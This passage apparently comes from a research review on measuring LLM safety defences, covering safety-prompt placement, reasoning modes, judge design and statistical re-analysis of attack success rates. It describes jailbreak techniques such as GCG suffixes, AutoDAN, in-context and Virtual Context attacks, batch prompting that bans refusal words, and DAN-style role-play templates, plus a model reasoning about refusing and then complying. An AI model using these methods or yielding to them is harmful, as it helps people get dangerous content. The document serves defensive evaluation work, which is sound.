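The template also determines where a developer can put the safety text. It usually goes in the system message, or in the user's message, either before the request or on both sides of it. Position could matter because some developers train models to give system messages priority, and because text after the request is closer to the start of the answer.

There is little direct evidence on how much the placement of a defence prompt matters. Xie and colleagues' placement test couldn't separate the effect of position from that of repetition. Lyu and colleagues compared Meta's safety prompt in the system message with self-reminder and with an in-context refusal example. These defences differ in text as well as position, so the results can't isolate the effect of position.

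Lyu and colleagues show that the ranking of the defences can depend on how the model was last trained. They trained Llama-2-7B on grade-school maths problems, with or without one of the defences in the training prompts, then measured the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 with each defence in place.

| Defence text in the maths training | ASR with Meta's prompt | ASR with self-reminder | ASR with refusal example |
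|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Meta's prompt | 18.1% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Self-reminder | 10.1% | 21.5% | 3.1% |
| Refusal example | 5.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |

In the last three rows, the defence used in the training prompts was the weakest of the three in testing. The maths problems were harmless, so training taught the model to be helpful in the format meant to trigger caution. Lyu and colleagues recommend training without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards. The top row compares the three defences most fairly, but its largest gap is only about four of the 400 requests.

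A clean test of position would use identical text in each place and include a version with the text appearing twice before the request. If putting the text on both sides of the request still worked better than putting it twice before, position would be a more likely explanation than repetition.

#### Models that don't take a system message

Some models have no system role. The chat template for Google's Gemma 2 has only user and model turns and returns an error if a developer supplies a system message, so the safety text must go in the user's first message. Gemma 3's template accepts a system message but moves its contents to the start of the first user turn. A tester could therefore report a result for a "system prompt" that the model received as part of a user turn.

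When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, it advised against using system prompts and recommended putting all instructions in the user's message. A few months later, it stated that an updated version supported system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment went against the original advice, which may have contributed, along with the limit on output length, to the low discriminability of the two R1-distilled models.

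Researchers comparing models therefore have to choose between consistent and realistic placement. Putting the safety text in the user's message for every model keeps its position the same, but few developers would put it there when a model has a system role. Following each model developer's recommendation is more realistic, but a difference between Gemma 2 and Llama could then come from the text's position as well as from the model. The first design is better for studying how models respond to a text, and the second for studying how safe they are in normal use. Either can compare defences fairly within one model.

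### What to keep equal and what to vary

When comparing defences on the same model, a tester should use the same documented template, interface and default system text in every condition, including the baseline. Averaging results over missing or incorrect templates makes little sense, because most of these are errors a developer should fix. If an attacker might be able to change the template, the tester should test that separately.

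A tester comparing the wording of two defences should put them in the same position in the prompt. Otherwise, either the wording or the position could explain a difference in results. But position is sometimes part of the design, as with self-reminder, and moving that text into the system message would test a different defence. In that case, the tester should keep each defence as its designers specified it and attribute any difference to the defence as a whole. The same applies to the order of several defences used together.

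Request wordings should vary, since nobody knows how users will phrase a harmful request. Each defence should face the same set of wordings, ideally including some that its designers never saw. With V wordings of each request, the average benefit is

Δ = (1/V) · Σ [ASR₀(v) − ASR_D(v)],

where ASR₀(v) is the rate without the defence on wording v, ASR_D(v) is the rate with it, and the sum runs over all V wordings. Using the same wordings on both sides prevents an unusually easy or difficult one from favouring either condition. The spread of the individual differences is also worth reporting. An average benefit of 20 points could mean that the defence helps by about that much on every wording, or that it helps by 40 points on half of them and does nothing for the rest.

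## Tests of the same model with reasoning on and off

Researchers use two designs to study how reasoning affects safety. In a switching test, they send the same requests to one model with its reasoning mode on and off. In a sibling comparison, they test a reasoning model against a related model that had different training. Only the switching test isolates the effect of the reasoning mode, because the results of a sibling comparison also reflect everything else that the training changed, including how readily each model refuses.

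Training for reasoning can weaken refusals even when the model doesn't reason. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its larger R1 model. These distilled models were generally less safe than the originals both with and without reasoning. In one test, each AdvBench request ended with text that imitated the start of a helpful chain of reasoning. The ASR of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 7.9% before the extra training and 58.6% after.

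*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for models that take images as well as text. On Hades, a set of image-based jailbreaks, the ASR was 19.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% for R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it. Suppressing the reasoning of several such models lowered their average ASR only from 44.0% to 31.1%, which suggests that the reasoning text is not the whole problem.

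Results from comparing the instruct and reasoning versions of a model may also reflect one developer's training choices. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that the instruct version of Ministral-3-14B was consistently safer than its reasoning version, but did not find this pattern in any of the other twelve model families it tested.

### Nine comparisons with higher ASRs under reasoning

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) reports nine comparisons, six of which test the same model with reasoning on and off. Those six cover four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and two commercial models, Alibaba's qwen-plus and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. The other three compare a DeepSeek reasoning model with a separate model that doesn't reason.

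The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and Yang used GCG suffixes and three other attacks.

- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to write jailbreak prompts in readable language.
- The in-context attack (ICA) puts a harmful question and a compliant answer before the request.
- Virtual Context inserts a special marker so that the model treats the start of a compliant answer as its own output.

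A response counted as harmful only if all three language models judging it rated it harmful. The table gives the AdvBench results for one switching test and one sibling comparison.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama 8B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.8% | 9.2% | 0.2% | 39.0% |
| ICA | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 43.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.9% | 40.2% | 0.3% | 58.6% |
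| Virtual Context | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

The average gap is about 8 percentage points when reasoning is switched on and off in the same model, and 43 between sibling models. The two comparisons use different models, so they don't show how much of the larger gap comes from training, but averaging the two kinds of result would still be a mistake.

The six switching tests produced 48 pairs of ASRs. The ASR was higher with reasoning on in 41 pairs, lower in four and equal in three. The largest exception was Qwen3-1.7B under ICA, where reasoning lowered the ASR on AdvBench from 75.6% to 55.2%.

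Four of the 48 pairs are probably duplicates. The AutoDAN results for Qwen3 are almost identical on AdvBench and HarmBench for all four model sizes. One HarmBench figure, 82.9%, can't come from single responses to its 400 requests, since 331 successes would give 82.75% and 332 would give 83%. The figure is possible with AdvBench's 520 requests, so the AdvBench results may appear under both benchmarks. Without the four duplicates, the ASR was higher with reasoning on in 37 of 44 pairs.

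The results for the commercial models are weaker evidence. To save computation, Yang tested these models only on attacks that had already succeeded against the open models. Since the open models failed more often with reasoning on, this selection may favour attacks that work when reasoning is on.

Yang also looked at why reasoning might make models less safe. Harmful responses tended to follow longer reasoning, and about a third of them mentioned educational purposes. But the length could be a result of complying rather than a cause, because a model that complies has to plan its answer, while one that refuses can stop early. About 80% of harmful responses also contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases, which Yang takes as a sign that the models detected that the request was harmful. The list includes "never", "is not" and "Hello!", so the 80% is weak evidence for this.

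The study also tested two defences with reasoning on. Putting "Please output a safe answer" before the request cut Qwen3-8B's ASR under AutoDAN on AdvBench from 40.2% to 21.5%, about the same rate as switching reasoning off with no defence. The other defence supplied the opening of the model's reasoning, including a promise to refuse unsafe input, and cut the ASR to 0%. Yang did not test either defence with reasoning off, so the results don't show whether their effect depends on the reasoning mode.

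### A test with lower ASRs under reasoning

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, found the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B. Their attack places one harmful question among 11 harmless ones, usually school maths problems, and tells the model to answer all 12 in a fixed format. It also bans words such as "sorry" and "cannot". They compared it with JAIL-CON, an earlier attack that makes a model work on two tasks at once.

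The tests used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Three safety classifiers evaluated each response, and an attack counted as successful if at least two of them labelled the response harmful.

| Attack | ASR, reasoning off | ASR, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Batch prompting | 82% | 65% |
| JAIL-CON | 86% | 68% |

With 100 requests, the difference for batch prompting has a standard error of about 6 points if the two sets of responses are independent, so a drop of 17 points is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test covers only one model and two attacks, and most attempts still succeeded with reasoning on.

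The disagreement with Yang is more likely to come from the attacks than from the choice of model, since both studies tested Qwen3-8B. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested ten models in both modes and found that the effect of reasoning depended on the attack, even with the same models and judge. When the testers added no attack text of their own, reasoning tended to raise the ASR on AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. When they wrote an encouraging opening into the model's response, reasoning lowered the ASR for most models. With the strongest version of that opening, GPT-OSS-120B had an ASR of 35.2% on AdvBench without reasoning and 0% with it.

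Reasoning may help here because it lets the model recover from a bad start. This could also apply to batch prompting, where a model that answers immediately has to follow the demanded format from the first word, while a model that reasons can examine each question first. But Kim and colleagues print one reasoning text in which Qwen3-8B recognised the harmful question and considered refusing, then answered it anyway.

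The starting rates differ as well. Without reasoning, batch prompting succeeded 82% of the time on Qwen3-8B, so there was a lot of room for reasoning to lower the rate. Three of the four attacks in Yang's AdvBench test succeeded less than 1% of the time, so reasoning could hardly have made the model safer against them. Starting rates don't explain every result, because reasoning raised AutoDAN's ASR on Qwen3-1.7B from 91.9% to 98.1%.

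### Whether the judge reads the reasoning

With reasoning on, a tester can count harm in the final answer only, or in either the reasoning or the answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports both for four models on SORRY-Bench, without the added attack text. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, classified each text nine times, and the majority label counted.

| Model | Harmful reasoning | Harmful answer | Harm in either | Harmful answer, reasoning off |
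|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.9% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.6% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Average | 10.9% | 10.8% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

Switching reasoning on raises the average ASR by 7.0 points if harm in either the reasoning or the answer counts, and by 1.5 points if only harm in the answer counts. About a third of the responses that count as harmful under the broader rule ended in a safe answer. For each model, the effect has the same direction under both rules but differs in size.

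On Qwen3-8B, 6.2% of responses had reasoning that the judge considered safe but a harmful answer. These made up more than half of the model's harmful answers, so a tester who monitored only the reasoning would miss most of them.

Ghosal and colleagues take three responses to each request and count the attack as successful if any of them has harm in its reasoning or its answer. They don't separate the two, but the averages in the table give an idea of how much their rule could matter. If every request had the same chance of success and attempts were independent, the ASR after three attempts would be 25.4% with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it would be 29.0% if only answers count and 41.4% if harm in either text counts. Counting the reasoning would widen the gap from 3.6 points to 16. Some of the difference between R1-Onevision and Qwen2.5-VL could therefore come from harmful reasoning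 that led to a safe answer.

Yang's judges apparently read both the reasoning and the answer, since the judging prompt includes a sample response with its reasoning. This may have increased the measured effect of reasoning mode. Kim and colleagues don't specify what their judges read. If they read the reasoning, the fall in harmful answers may have been larger than the reported 17 points.

If users can see the reasoning, as they usually can with open models, it makes sense to count harm in either the reasoning or the answer. If a service hides the reasoning, only the answer matters for misuse by its users. In both cases, the tester should report the harm rates for the reasoning and the answer separately.

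Reasoning text can also cause a judge to misclassify a response. A model may write that a request is illegal and dangerous before giving instructions for it, so a judge that searches for refusal phrases may count the response as a refusal. In Yang's check of 1,440 responses, keyword matching agreed with the unanimous verdict of the three judges only 60% of the time.

### Whether reasoning improves discrimination

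Neither Yang nor Kim and colleagues sent harmless requests when they compared the two modes, so their results can't show whether reasoning helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless requests, mainly from sets that test for over-refusal.

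Each model gave 32 responses to each request in each mode, and the outcome was whether most of them were refusals. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70% to 97% of requests had the same outcome in both modes. Where the outcome changed, reasoning mostly made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi comply with more requests, both harmful and harmless, while it made GPT-OSS refuse more of both. No model clearly improved on both kinds. Reasoning therefore seems to change readiness to refuse (c) more than discriminability (d').

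There are two reasons for caution. First, the judge checked only the final answer for refusals. A response counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers classified it as one. Anything else counted as compliance, even a safe reply that reinterpreted the request. Kim, Park and Choi noticed that Qwen3-4B often responds this way. If reasoning makes such replies more common, the ASR will rise without any increase in harm.

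Kim and colleagues switched reasoning off and measured an ASR of 2.0% for Qwen3-8B on plain JailbreakBench requests. Ri and colleagues left reasoning on and measured 29.8%. The gap of almost 28 points is not an estimate of the effect of reasoning, because Kim and colleagues counted harmful responses, while Ri and colleagues counted responses that weren't refusals.

The second reason is how Ri and colleagues removed the reasoning. They made the models answer with no reasoning text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B to do this when reasoning is turned off, but the other three models have no off setting, so the format may have differed from the one they were trained on. That difference could change refusals by itself, as a missing chat template can.

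#### A safety sentence inside the reasoning

Ri and colleagues also tested a defence called SafePath, which starts the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." The table gives their results with reasoning on. The last two columns give d' and c, calculated from the published rates.

| Model and condition | ASR | Over-refusal rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
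| Qwen3-8B, SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafePath | 30.7% | 49.1% | 0.53 | −0.24 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath | 31.9% | 71.9% | −0.11 | −0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 | −0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SafePath | 22.5% | 48.8% | 0.79 | −0.36 |

GPT-OSS looks more than three times as safe as Qwen3 on ASR alone. Much of that difference arises because GPT-OSS refuses more readily in general, and it also declined 44.9% of the harmless requests. The d' values are low partly because the test sets combine disguised harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious.

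The added sentence lowered c on all four models. It also raised d' somewhat on Qwen3 and Olmo, so its effect there may not be a pure trade-off. Phi did worse with the added sentence, refusing a slightly larger share of harmless requests than of harmful ones.

### How early the model settles on an outcome

To find out why reasoning changed so few outcomes, Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliances, was 76% to 88% depending on the model. A classifier that received only the first token did little better than chance. The internal state was weakly predictive through most of the request and became strongly predictive near the end of the input, just before the model began to write.

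An early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, since some requests are so easy that the outcome is never in doubt. The team therefore tested how much the later reasoning could still change. They sampled eight reasoning texts for each request, cut each one at various points and generated eight answers from every cut. For a share q of refusals among those answers, they calculated

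4q(1 − q),

which is 0 if all the answers have the same outcome and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after only the first fifth of the reasoning. For comparison, answers that split 95 to 5 would give 0.19.

This is good evidence that the last four fifths of the reasoning rarely change the outcome. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the first fifth, because the model could still reach different outcomes on the same request if its reasoning began differently.

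A third experiment looked at apparent changes of mind. Language models labelled each sentence in a sample of reasoning texts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the texts switched direction at least once. For each switch, Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. Most of the others moved the answers in the expected direction, so real deliberation seems to occur, but rarely.

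Ghosal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they intervened in the reasoning. Their method, SafeThink, checks each step with a safety classifier and adds "Wait, think safely" if the step looks unsafe. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the whole response safe. Phrases that mentioned safety raised the safety score above the threshold, but "Wait, think again" did not.

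Ri and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues' finding that many poorly aligned reasoning models maintain a strong internal signal to refuse through most of their reasoning, then lose it just before the answer. This finding and the earlier one can both be true if the late loss of the signal is itself predictable from the start. The batch-prompting example, in which Qwen3-8B considered refusing and then complied, looks similar to the pattern Yin and colleagues found.

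Early commitment could help a safety prompt, because the prompt comes before the reasoning and can affect the internal state from which the outcome is already largely predictable. Early commitment also suggests that longer reasoning won't necessarily make up for a poorly worded prompt. Neither team tested this with system prompts.

### Token limits, temperature and effort

Reasoning uses output tokens, so a token limit that is more than enough with reasoning off may cut off the answer with reasoning on. Ri and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens of reasoning. If a model reached that limit, they ended its reasoning and gave it another 1,024 tokens for an answer. This happened in at most 0.88% of responses without a defence, so it can't have affected their main results much.

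A low limit could reverse a comparison. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests with reasoning off and would comply with 40 with reasoning on. The limit cuts off 30 of the reasoning runs before they reach an answer, including 25 that would have complied. A judge that reads only answers then finds 15 harmful responses, so reasoning appears to make the model safer. The limit may well cut off the harmful runs in particular, since Yang found that harmful responses followed longer reasoning.

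Sampling settings can cause a similar error. Kim and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Alibaba advises against this for Qwen3 with reasoning on because it can lead to endless repetition. A response that gets stuck repeating itself contains no harmful answer, so some of the 17-point drop could come from unfinished responses. Reporting how many responses reached an answer in each mode would show whether it did.

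Alibaba recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. A tester can use these settings to measure each mode as developers are likely to use it, or use the same temperature for both to better isolate the effect of reasoning. The two temperatures are close, and running both versions would be an easy way to check whether the difference matters.

The amount of reasoning also matters. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at different fractions of its natural length and also forced models to continue past their usual stopping point. For most of the models, more reasoning led to more compliance with both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-OSS again showed the opposite pattern, with a lower ASR and more over-refusal. Forcing models to reason past their usual stopping point made little difference.

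Choosing a lower effort level can change how the model reasons from the first sentence, so it is different from cutting a text short. A model with low, medium and high settings needs a separate test at each one, with the same system prompt and enough tokens to finish. Readers also need to know the effort level, system prompt and token limit to interpret a refusal rate in a developer's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

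## A study that crosses defences with reasoning modes

To find out whether a safety prompt works equally well with and without reasoning, a tester needs at least four conditions on one model: reasoning off and on, each with and without the prompt. Few studies include all four. Luo and Han kept reasoning off, and Yang tested defences only with reasoning on. Wang and colleagues at Peking University ran all four on Qwen3-8B with two safety prompts.

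The role-oriented prompt tells the model that it is a safe, helpful and harmless assistant that should always put user safety first and refuse harmful requests "politely but firmly". The task-oriented prompt tells the model that its task is to give helpful, accurate and safe responses, and that it must refuse anything that could harm individuals or society.

They put each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into six fixed jailbreak templates, producing 3,120 inputs per condition. Three of the templates, AIM, DAN and Evil Confident, are instructions to play a character without ethical limits. The other three require an agreeable opening, forbid the usual refusal phrases or turn the request into a poem. The table gives the safe rates.

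| Model | No defence | Role-oriented prompt | Task-oriented prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 75.6% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, reasoning off | 84.3% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 96.5% |

Both prompts helped in every row of the table. Wang and colleagues report average gains of 15.2 points for the role prompt and 12.8 for the task prompt, but these figures don't match the table. The averages are 19.4 and 15.7 across all five rows, and 14.6 and 13.2 across the four rows without reasoning.

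On AdvBench, the role prompt's advantage over the task prompt averages only 1.4 points across the four rows without reasoning, and the task prompt did better on Pangu and Qwen-7B. The only large gap on AdvBench is 13.4 points, for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. On HarmBench, the role prompt did better than the task prompt on Pangu, at 93.2% compared with 89.2%.

Qwen3-8B is also the only model that the study tested with defences in both modes. Without a defence, turning on Pangu's reasoning mode cut its safe rate under the six attacks from 84.3% to 42.1%, a larger drop than on Qwen3-8B. Pangu would therefore have been a useful second case, but the study reports no defence results for its reasoning mode.

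The mix of attacks may also matter. On Pangu with reasoning off and no defence, AIM and the template that requires an agreeable opening produced 69% of the successful attacks. Wang and colleagues don't break down the defended results by attack. Half of their templates assign the model a character, and a defence prompt that assigns it a competing identity might work unusually well against those.

### The choice of scale

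Whether the role prompt works better with reasoning on depends on the scale used to measure the improvement. The table gives Qwen3-8B's AdvBench safe rates as ASRs and compares the improvement on three scales.

| | Role prompt, reasoning off | Role prompt, reasoning on | Task prompt, reasoning off | Task prompt, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without the prompt | 24.4% | 48.0% | 24.4% | 48.0% |
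| ASR with the prompt | 1.2% | 9.2% | 6.9% | 22.6% |
| Absolute reduction, in points | 23.2 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 25.4 |
| Relative reduction | 95% | 81% | 72% | 53% |
| Odds ratio | 26.6 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The odds of a successful attack are the successes divided by the failures. If p₀ is the ASR without the prompt and p₁ the ASR with it, the odds ratio is

[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)].

A ratio of 26.6 means that the prompt divided the odds by 26.6.

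Both prompts had a larger effect with reasoning on when measured in percentage points, but a larger effect with reasoning off on the other two scales. The percentage-point result was almost unavoidable for the role prompt, because even a perfect defence could have removed only 24.4 points with reasoning off.

Relative reductions have a different weakness, since they depend on which outcome the tester counts. The role prompt cut harmful responses by a larger proportion with reasoning off. But it raised safe responses by 31% with reasoning off and 75% with it on, so a tester who counted safe responses would conclude that the prompt had a larger effect with reasoning on. The odds ratio and the threshold model from signal detection theory each give the same answer for either outcome. In the threshold model, the role prompt's effect was 1.56 standard deviations with reasoning off and 1.28 with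 it on.

The best scale depends on the decision. A developer who has already decided to use reasoning can look at the 38.8-point drop, which is the number of harmful responses the role prompt prevents per 100 attacks of this kind. A developer deciding whether to turn reasoning on, with the role prompt in place, should compare the ASR of 1.2% with reasoning off to the 9.2% with it on. The prompt shrinks the gap between the modes from 23.6 points to 8.0, but it raises the ratio between their ASRs from two to almost eight. Reporting all four rates lets each reader calculate the relevant figure.

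The role prompt shows the same pattern on HarmBench. Its absolute reduction rose from 32.5 points with reasoning off to 47.7 with it on, but its odds ratio fell from 16.8 to 11.9. The task prompt's odds ratio was 3.1 with reasoning off and 3.3 with it on, so there is little evidence that reasoning weakens that prompt when measured by odds ratio.

Without a defence prompt, the gap in harmful answers between reasoning modes also varies between studies. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) measured a rise from 35.4% to 41.4% on Qwen3-8B, using 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection. This gap is much smaller than the one from 24.4% to 48.0%, so a defence prompt could reduce harmful answers by a much more similar number of percentage points in the two modes.

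### Role or wording

The role prompt describes an identity and the task prompt describes a job, but they also differ in how they treat safety. The role prompt tells the model always to prioritise safety. The task prompt has no such rule and lists "helpful" and "accurate" before "safe". Zhang and colleagues built their goal prioritisation defence around this kind of rule, and the defence worked well on several models. The role prompt's advantage could therefore come from this rule rather than from the identity it describes.

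One way to check would be to move the priority rule from the role prompt to the task prompt. If the advantage moved with the rule, the identity would not be the cause. Each version would still need several wordings.

### Recalculating the effect of examples

Wang and colleagues' main claim is that adding three few-shot demonstrations makes the role prompt safer and the task prompt less safe. The table shows how many percentage points the AdvBench safe rate changed when they added ordinary questions and answers or examples of refusals. The first two averages are recalculated from the individual results.

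| Model | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu, reasoning off | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average of the four without reasoning | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |
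| Average of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Average in the paper | +2.0 | +2.2 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

The published averages for the task prompt include the reasoning mode, but those for the role prompt don't. The +2.0 equals the average of the three positive changes, which leaves out both the reasoning mode and Llama-2's small loss, so it doesn't match either set of rows. When all the averages use all five rows, the benefit to the role prompt disappears.

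Without reasoning, the averages still have opposite signs for the two prompts. But the results vary so much between models that none of the four averages differs significantly from zero in a standard t-test. Qwen-7B alone accounts for more than three quarters of the average loss from adding ordinary examples to the task prompt.

Qwen3-8B doesn't fit the claim even with reasoning off. Ordinary examples helped both prompts and refusal examples hurt both, so the kind of example mattered more than the kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues say that examples consistently degrade the task prompt, but on HarmBench, ordinary examples raised its safe rate from 84.8% to 93.2%. They recommend the role prompt with refusal examples for models without reasoning, but on AdvBench that combination made Qwen3-8B less safe than the role prompt alone.

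With reasoning on, both kinds of example hurt both prompts. Refusal examples multiplied the role prompt's ASR by about 2.5 in both modes, from 1.2% to 3.1% with reasoning off and from 9.2% to 22.4% with it on, although the drop in safe rate was much larger with reasoning on (13.2 points, compared with 1.9). The modes differed more clearly on ordinary examples, which helped with reasoning off and hurt with it on. As a result, the best of the tested defences for Qwen3-8B was the role prompt with ordinary examples when reasoning was off (99.8% safe rate) and the role prompt alone when it was on (90.8%).

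#### Results across the four test sets

Wang and colleagues also averaged the changes over AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest and SG-Bench, a set of 1,442 malicious requests. With the reasoning mode included, adding ordinary examples lowered the role prompt's safe rate by 0.6 points, and adding refusals lowered it by 0.9. The task prompt's safe rate fell by 3.0 and 4.0 points, respectively. All four changes are smaller than their standard deviations, which range from 3.1 to 7.6 points.

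For the role prompt with ordinary examples, the paper gives enough detail to exclude the reasoning-mode results, which makes the average change +0.8 points. Pangu gained 2.4 points on average and Qwen3-8B gained 1.0, while Llama-2 and Qwen-7B each lost a fraction of a point. The evidence that examples strengthen role prompts therefore comes mostly from one model, Pangu.

The study also lacks a condition with examples but no system prompt. Its "interaction effect" is

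Δ(s, F) = SafeRate(s ⊕ F) − SafeRate(s),

which is the effect of adding examples F to one system prompt s. An interaction in the usual statistical sense is the difference between two such effects. Wang and colleagues can compare the role prompt with the task prompt in this way, but they can't show whether either prompt changes what the examples would have done by themselves.

### What counted as safe

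The judge was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it labels each response for safety and, separately, for whether it is a refusal. A response can therefore count as a refusal but not as safe, as at least 11.2% of Pangu's responses to plain requests did with reasoning on.

This overlap would occur if the model reasoned harmfully before refusing and the judge read both the reasoning and the refusal. Qwen3Guard's training data included reasoning text, so it could have judged such responses, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they gave it the reasoning. If they did, some of Qwen3-8B's drop from 75.6% to 52.0% could come from responses whose final answers were safe, and some of the role prompt's 38.8-point gain could come from safer reasoning that a user might never see.

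Errors in the refusal label could also contribute to the overlap. On one test set, about 17% of the responses that this judge labelled as refusals were not refusals. That share is probably lower when a model refuses most requests, so these errors may not explain the whole overlap.

Qwen3Guard also has a third safety label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Testers can count this label as safe or unsafe, and the better choice varied between the test sets in the Qwen3Guard report. Wang and colleagues define the safe rate as the share of responses classified as safe, which suggests that they counted controversial responses as successful attacks. If reasoning makes a model discuss a sensitive topic at greater length before declining, counting controversial responses this way could affect the two modes differently.

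#### Missing information on over-refusal

Wang and colleagues tested for over-refusal by applying the jailbreak templates to XSTest prompts. They subtracted the share of unsafe responses from the share of refusals and treated a large gap as a sign of over-refusal. But a perfect model would refuse XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and safely answer the other 250, so its gap would be 44.4 points even though it made no mistaken refusals. Qwen3-8B's gap was 18.0 points with reasoning off and −5.4 with it on.

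The study doesn't report how often each defence made a model refuse the 250 safe prompts, so readers can't calculate d' or c for either system prompt. The role prompt may simply have made Qwen3-8B refuse more prompts of every kind.

### The Bayesian and attention explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the opposite effects of examples with two theories. For the role prompt, they treat the model as if it were inferring what kind of behaviour the context calls for. If θ is a possible kind of behaviour and the examples F consist of questions x_i with answers y_i, then

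P(θ | F) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(y_i | x_i, θ).

The role prompt is supposed to make assistant-like behaviour very likely from the start. Refusals are more likely under safe behaviour than under unsafe behaviour, so each refusal example strengthens the safe interpretation.

This argument is not specific to roles. A refusal example is also evidence for safe behaviour after a task prompt, so the formula predicts that examples should help both prompts. The formula also does not easily explain the pattern across models. Wang and colleagues suggest that Pangu gained most from ordinary examples because its starting safe rate of 94.9% left more room to improve. But Qwen-7B started at 94.6% and gained only 0.6 points, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on had the most room to improve and lost 5.0 points.

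For the task prompt, they switch to an argument about attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one. If the instruction has length L₀ and the examples have length L_F, they argue that the instruction's share of attention falls roughly as

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F).

The task prompt has 26 words, so adding three 25-word examples would reduce its share of the total words to 26/101, or about 26%. The role prompt has only 22 words, so the same examples would reduce its share to about 23%. The formula therefore predicts slightly more damage to the role prompt.

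They add that a role description benefits from its position at the start of the input, while the examples push a task instruction into the middle, where models tend to use information less well. However, their own definition of a defence puts both prompts in the same position, at the start and before the examples.

The predicted effect of length isn't clear in the data either. Wang and colleagues argue that refusal examples do more damage because they are longer, but the one refusal example they print is shorter than the ordinary one. Without the reasoning mode, the two kinds of example also did almost the same damage to the task prompt on average (7.0 and 6.9 points).

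Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypotheses and that they did not examine the models' attention directly. The results could be real even if both explanations are wrong, but the explanations give little reason to expect other role and task prompts to behave the same way.

### Putting the reminder inside the reasoning

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, test a defence called SafeRemind, which adds a safety reminder while the model is reasoning, whereas a system prompt comes before the reasoning starts. The method requires control over text generation, which many commercial services don't allow.

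The reminder starts by questioning whether the request is harmful, then lists categories that the model must not help with and warns that a disclaimer may not be enough. To decide when to insert it, SafeRemind checks the entropy of the next token at the end of each line:

H = −Σ p_v · log p_v,

where p_v is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Low entropy means that the model is confident about what comes next. If H is below 0.5, the software inserts the reminder, at most once per response by default, and the model continues from there.

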